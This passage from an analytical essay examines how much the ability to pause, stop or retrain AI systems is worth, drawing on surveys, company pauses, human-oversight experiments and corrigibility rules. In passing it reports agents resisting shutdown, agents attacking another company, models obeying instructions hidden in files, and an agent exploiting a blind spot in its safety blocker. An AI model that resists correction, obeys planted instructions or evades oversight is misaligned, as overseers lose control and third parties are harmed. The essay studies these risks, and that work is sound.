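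An analyst could use such a decision to set a lower limit on what avoiding a serious incident is worth to the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs $500 million and the company believes it lowers the chance of the incident by 2 percentage points. Avoiding the incident must be worth at least $25 billion to the company. If the company believes the pause lowers the chance by 20 points, the limit falls to $2.5 billion. Outsiders usually know neither the cost nor the belief, so they can't calculate the limit with any confidence.

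OpenAI may also have paused to protect its reputation or legal position. By August, it had traced a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face to its own agents, which gave it reason to worry about lawsuits and bad press. If that was the motive, the pause would show how much the company valued avoiding blame, which could be more or less than the value of preventing harm to others. A pause ordered before outsiders knew of any problem would be better evidence that the company cared about the harm itself.

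Announced pauses are also a biased sample, because outsiders rarely hear about the times managers considered pausing and decided against it. Developers could correct this by recording each serious proposal to pause, including those they rejected, along with its expected cost and the danger that prompted it.

These pauses show what stopping was worth once a danger had become visible, but the value of being able to stop also depends on how often such dangers arise. Because the decisions were made outside user conversations, a reward model trained only on comparisons of chatbot answers would learn nothing from them directly. The language model it was built from may have been trained on news reports about similar pauses, but those reports would affect the reward model's initial weights rather than its preference data.

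### Asking people what they would pay

Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, recounts that a risk assessment for oil tankers in Alaska had predicted one major spill every ten years unless shippers took precautions. By the time the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, shippers had given up some of the main precautions, including escort tugs, which seemed expensive and unnecessary. After the spill, the Coast Guard required tugs again. Soon afterwards, another supertanker lost power and drifted towards a reef, and a tug pushed it clear. Tugs had to take control of tankers three more times by 2010.

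Economists can ask people directly what such protection is worth to them, a method called contingent valuation. Carson and colleagues asked a sample of Americans about a plan to prevent another spill like the *Exxon Valdez*, and estimated that the public would pay about $3 billion for it. Another estimate put the loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million. Most of the people surveyed would never visit that coast, so records of visits could not have revealed what they would pay to protect it.

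In some surveys, researchers quote different people different prices for a plan and ask whether they would support it. The share who say yes should fall as the price rises, and researchers use that decline to estimate willingness to pay. A similar survey could ask factory workers, or the public, what they would pay to keep a stop button or to preserve a developer's ability to retrain an AI system. Like a choice between insurance networks, this question is about having the option, so the answer does not depend on anyone having used it.

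Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls the method hopeless and argues that respondents often make up their answers on the spot. One of his objections is hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to say they would pay more than they really would. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35 across 28 studies, with some much higher ratios. In a review of 50 papers, Kanya et al. (2019) found an average ratio of 3.2 and a range from 0.7 to 11.8.

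An analyst can divide a stated value by such ratios to see whether the bias would change a decision. Suppose a panel says it would pay 6.75 units a run to keep the machine's stop. Dividing by 1.35 gives 5 units, by 3.2 about 2.1, and by 11.8 about 0.57. The stop costs 0.5, so it is worth keeping in every case, although the estimates differ almost ninefold. But researchers can calculate these ratios only for things people can really be asked to pay for, and the ratio for protection against a rare disaster may be outside this range.

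Researchers also try to reduce the bias with "cheap talk", a script that warns respondents about it before they answer. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found that these scripts lowered stated values by about 20% on average, though their effectiveness varied. Correcting stated values that are 1.35 times actual values would take a 26% reduction.

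People may also offer to pay nearly the same amount whatever the size of the benefit. In a survey in a shopping mall, respondents would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil as to save 200,000. This would seriously distort estimates of the value of protection. If a panel would pay 5 units a run to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault but only 6 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance, the first answer implies that a fault costs 50,000 units and the second that it costs 6,000.

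Carson replies that respondents to the bird survey were also told that even the largest number was only about 2% of the population, so they could reasonably treat the three cases as similar. When another researcher repeated the survey with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered considerably more for the larger share. Carson also found 30 earlier tests in which respondents offered more for larger benefits. But he concedes that people often misunderstand small probabilities in these surveys, as they do when they buy insurance. Diagrams can help, so a survey about a stop button should illustrate the odds as well as state them.

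People's answers also depend on whether the question treats them as already owning the good. They usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and Hausman counts this gap against the method. Carson answers that economic theory predicts a large gap for public goods with no close substitute, and that real markets show similar gaps. If people can already pause an AI system, an analyst would have to choose between asking what they would pay to keep that power and asking what they would accept for losing it. The second question will probably produce a higher figure.

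Some theory also predicts that survey values will be too low. Samuelson, who founded the theory of revealed preference, argued in 1954 that people would understate their interest in a public good in the hope that others would pay for it. Carson thinks surveys work best when respondents believe their answers could affect policy and that they would really have to pay. In 83 studies that compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as travel to a fishing site, the survey value was on average 0.89 times the inferred value. This is reassuring for fishing sites, but the check needs evidence from use, so nobody can repeat it for a safeguard that people have never used.

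In the *Exxon Valdez* dispute, Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment, and Hausman edited a volume of research that Exxon had sponsored. In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) dispute Hausman's conclusions but do not claim that the debate is settled. Carson's strongest argument is that leaving a benefit out of a calculation because it is hard to measure amounts to valuing it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong for something the public cares about. A wide range of estimates that excludes zero would be more useful to the factory owner than an empty log.

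### Judging simulated disasters

A simulator can show people disasters that survey respondents would have to imagine from a description. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues present a method that creates short scenes for a person to label as good, neutral or unsafe. The method looks for scenes that differ from earlier ones, scenes for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, and scenes with very high or very low predicted rewards. Labels for the high-reward scenes are useful because some of these scenes may be disasters that the model incorrectly rates as successes.

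People may find the most informative scenes hard to judge. The method worked best with realistic scenes in a driving game, but it needed unrealistic ones in the navigation task, because the trap was far from anywhere the agent would normally go. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, who always label scenes correctly, so their results do not show how well people would judge an unfamiliar disaster.

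*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena to train a neural network to predict what would happen there. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching imagined scenes and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. The resulting agent ate, on average, two of the three apples in the arena. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls off the edge than ordinary reinforcement learning, even counting the contractors' own falls. In another version of the arena, bumping into certain blocks interfered with the agent's reward signal, so researchers can also use the method to ask about damage to an agent's own controls.

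These methods show what is dangerous but little about how bad it is. Reddy and colleagues fixed the rewards for good, neutral and unsafe in advance. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors drew curves between −1 and 1, so a minor crash and a fatal one could both get the lowest score. The contractors were also told to draw negative values near the edge, so the experiment tested whether people could communicate a known danger, not whether questions could reveal what they feared.

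A developer could learn the size of the danger by showing people the same scenes, then asking how much delay they would accept to make such an outcome less likely. Vivid scenes could make people exaggerate the risk, so the developer should also ask some who have read only a description.

### Watching an agent as it learns

People can also supply examples of danger by stepping in before it causes harm. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn an Atari game and block any move that would cause a catastrophe. They then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over from the person. Nothing in these games is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to avoid in each, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong.

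The method prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames. An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed when the agent discovered that it could earn extra points by dying in an unusual corner of the screen, which the Blocker did not recognise as a catastrophe.

The cost of a person's time depends on how rare the danger is:

C = t · ρ · N

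Here t is the time a person needs to check one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, and multiplying them gives a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the same training would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would need a person to watch for at least a year.

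The safer the agent, the more runs it takes to produce each example of danger. At one fault in 10,000 runs, the factory machine would need 1.2 million runs to produce 120 faults, which would take 137 years at one run an hour. Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early in training, or calling on a person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. For a real factory, the agent would have to seek out catastrophes in a simulator.

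Blocking a move shows that the overseer found it unacceptable, but not whether the move would have lost 100 units or 100,000. The hours spent watching may be better evidence of value, because the overseer gives up that time to keep the protection. An employer who pays someone $50 an hour to watch a machine for a year, when no law requires it, reveals that the expected benefit is worth at least those wages to them. In this study, two of the researchers did the watching themselves to test a method, so their hours reveal little about what anyone would pay to prevent a real catastrophe.

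Saunders and colleagues also found that a penalty alone may not keep an agent safe. In Pong, an agent that had learned to avoid catastrophes gradually forgot how, and relearned only by causing new ones. An agent may therefore need continual reinforcement during training to retain even a correct value for a rare loss.

### Setting the value by rule

Developers can also tell a model how to treat pausing and retraining without estimating what either is worth. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to undermine the ability of those legitimately responsible for it to adjust, correct, retrain or shut it down, though Claude may object openly. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgment, and accepts that this will lead to worse outcomes in cases where resisting would have been right. The 2025 version of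 OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, said they should not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

The main argument for a rule is that a long record without faults cannot weaken it. The same argument supports the absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose. A written rule is also easier for outsiders to examine and criticise than a number inside a reward model.

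A rule can cover keeping an option available as well as using it. Thorstad recounts a 2015 definition of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which an agent should tolerate people's attempts to shut it down or alter it. The agent should also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, and preserve people's ability to correct it as the system changes. Under the full definition, an agent that found that its shutdown button was disconnected would have a reason to reconnect it before anyone needed it.

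However, a rule that gives holding absolute priority would be unworkable. Almost any change to a computer system makes some later correction slightly harder, so an agent that refused every such change would never finish moving a company's records. Someone still has to decide whether being able to reverse the move is worth a week's delay. That requires estimating the safeguard's value, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

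A rule also has to specify who may give the command. If an agent stops for anyone, an attacker could shut down a hospital's records by hiding an instruction in a file, and some models in Biyani and colleagues' tests did stop for planted requests. The developer who writes the rule may also have its own interests, and could make an AI system easy for the company to correct but hard for a regulator to stop. Models learn to follow a rule through training, so the rule could have less effect if developers train them with a reward model that undervalues pausing.

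Thorstad offers a different reason to doubt that agents need a special rule. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, then prefer to stop because it treats the request as a sign of danger. This is plausible for an agent with roughly accurate beliefs about the danger. But the factory machine's agent would carry on after a press if the loss it had learned was far too small, and a rule would help in that case.

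A developer could adopt a firm rule to obey stop commands and use estimates for everything else. Obeying a mistaken command usually wastes little, so the rule does little harm when the sender's identity is certain. The developer would still have to estimate how much time or money to spend keeping the command available, and evidence from surveys or maintenance records can at least narrow that estimate.

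### When protection costs too much

Protection can also be overvalued, and some designs for safe shutdown may prevent a lot of useful work. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax. His example is a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds where pressing a button makes the game last longer. They wanted the agents to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without preferring longer or shorter games. Such an agent would have no incentive to resist shutdown in order to collect more coins.

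In Thorstad's version, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained with the new method presses it only about half the time. If the longer game offered 100 coins and the shorter game 1, this agent would average about 50. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

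The missing coins are a real loss if the button stands for accepting more work that the overseer would welcome, since the agent refuses that work half the time. But if pressing it stands for blocking her attempt to end the game, the agent is giving up coins that it should not have collected. Thorstad's example shows that the loss can be large in principle, but a small gridworld can't show how large it would be for a coding agent. He accepts that some safety improvements are worth a loss in performance, and argues that developers need to know how serious resistance to shutdown is before they make that trade here.

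We can use the factory machine to compare the losses from the two errors. Suppose nobody watches it, but a sensor sounds an alarm before 1% of runs. The chance of a fault is 1 in 100 after an alarm and 1 in a million otherwise. The owner can leave the machine idle for any run. Idling is worth 0, a completed run is worth 1 unit, and the true loss from a fault is 50,000 units.

| Loss the owner expects from a fault | Runs without an alarm | Runs after an alarm | True average result per run |
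|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | About −4 |
| 50,000 | Goes ahead | Leaves idle | About 0.94 |
| 5 million | Leaves idle | Leaves idle | 0 |

The owner who expects a loss of 50 units ignores every alarm and does about 5 units a run worse than the best policy. The owner who expects a loss of 5 million never uses the machine and does 0.94 units a run worse. An analyst choosing between these estimates should therefore prefer the high one unless it is more than about five times as likely as the low one to be wrong.

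The analyst also doesn't need a precise estimate. For any expected loss between 100 and 1 million units, the correct policy is to stop after an alarm and run otherwise. A survey that is wrong by a factor of three, or even ten, would be good enough here. More research would be worthwhile only if the plausible range extended beyond those limits.

When stopping is itself dangerous, a machine should stop only at a higher chance of a fault. A ventilator that shuts down needlessly can kill the patient, so its designer can't treat a false alarm as a lost unit of output. If a needless stop does 1,000 units of harm and an unstopped fault does 50,000, the ventilator should keep running until the chance of a fault exceeds about 2%. A designer who copied the factory's lower threshold would stop the ventilator far too often.
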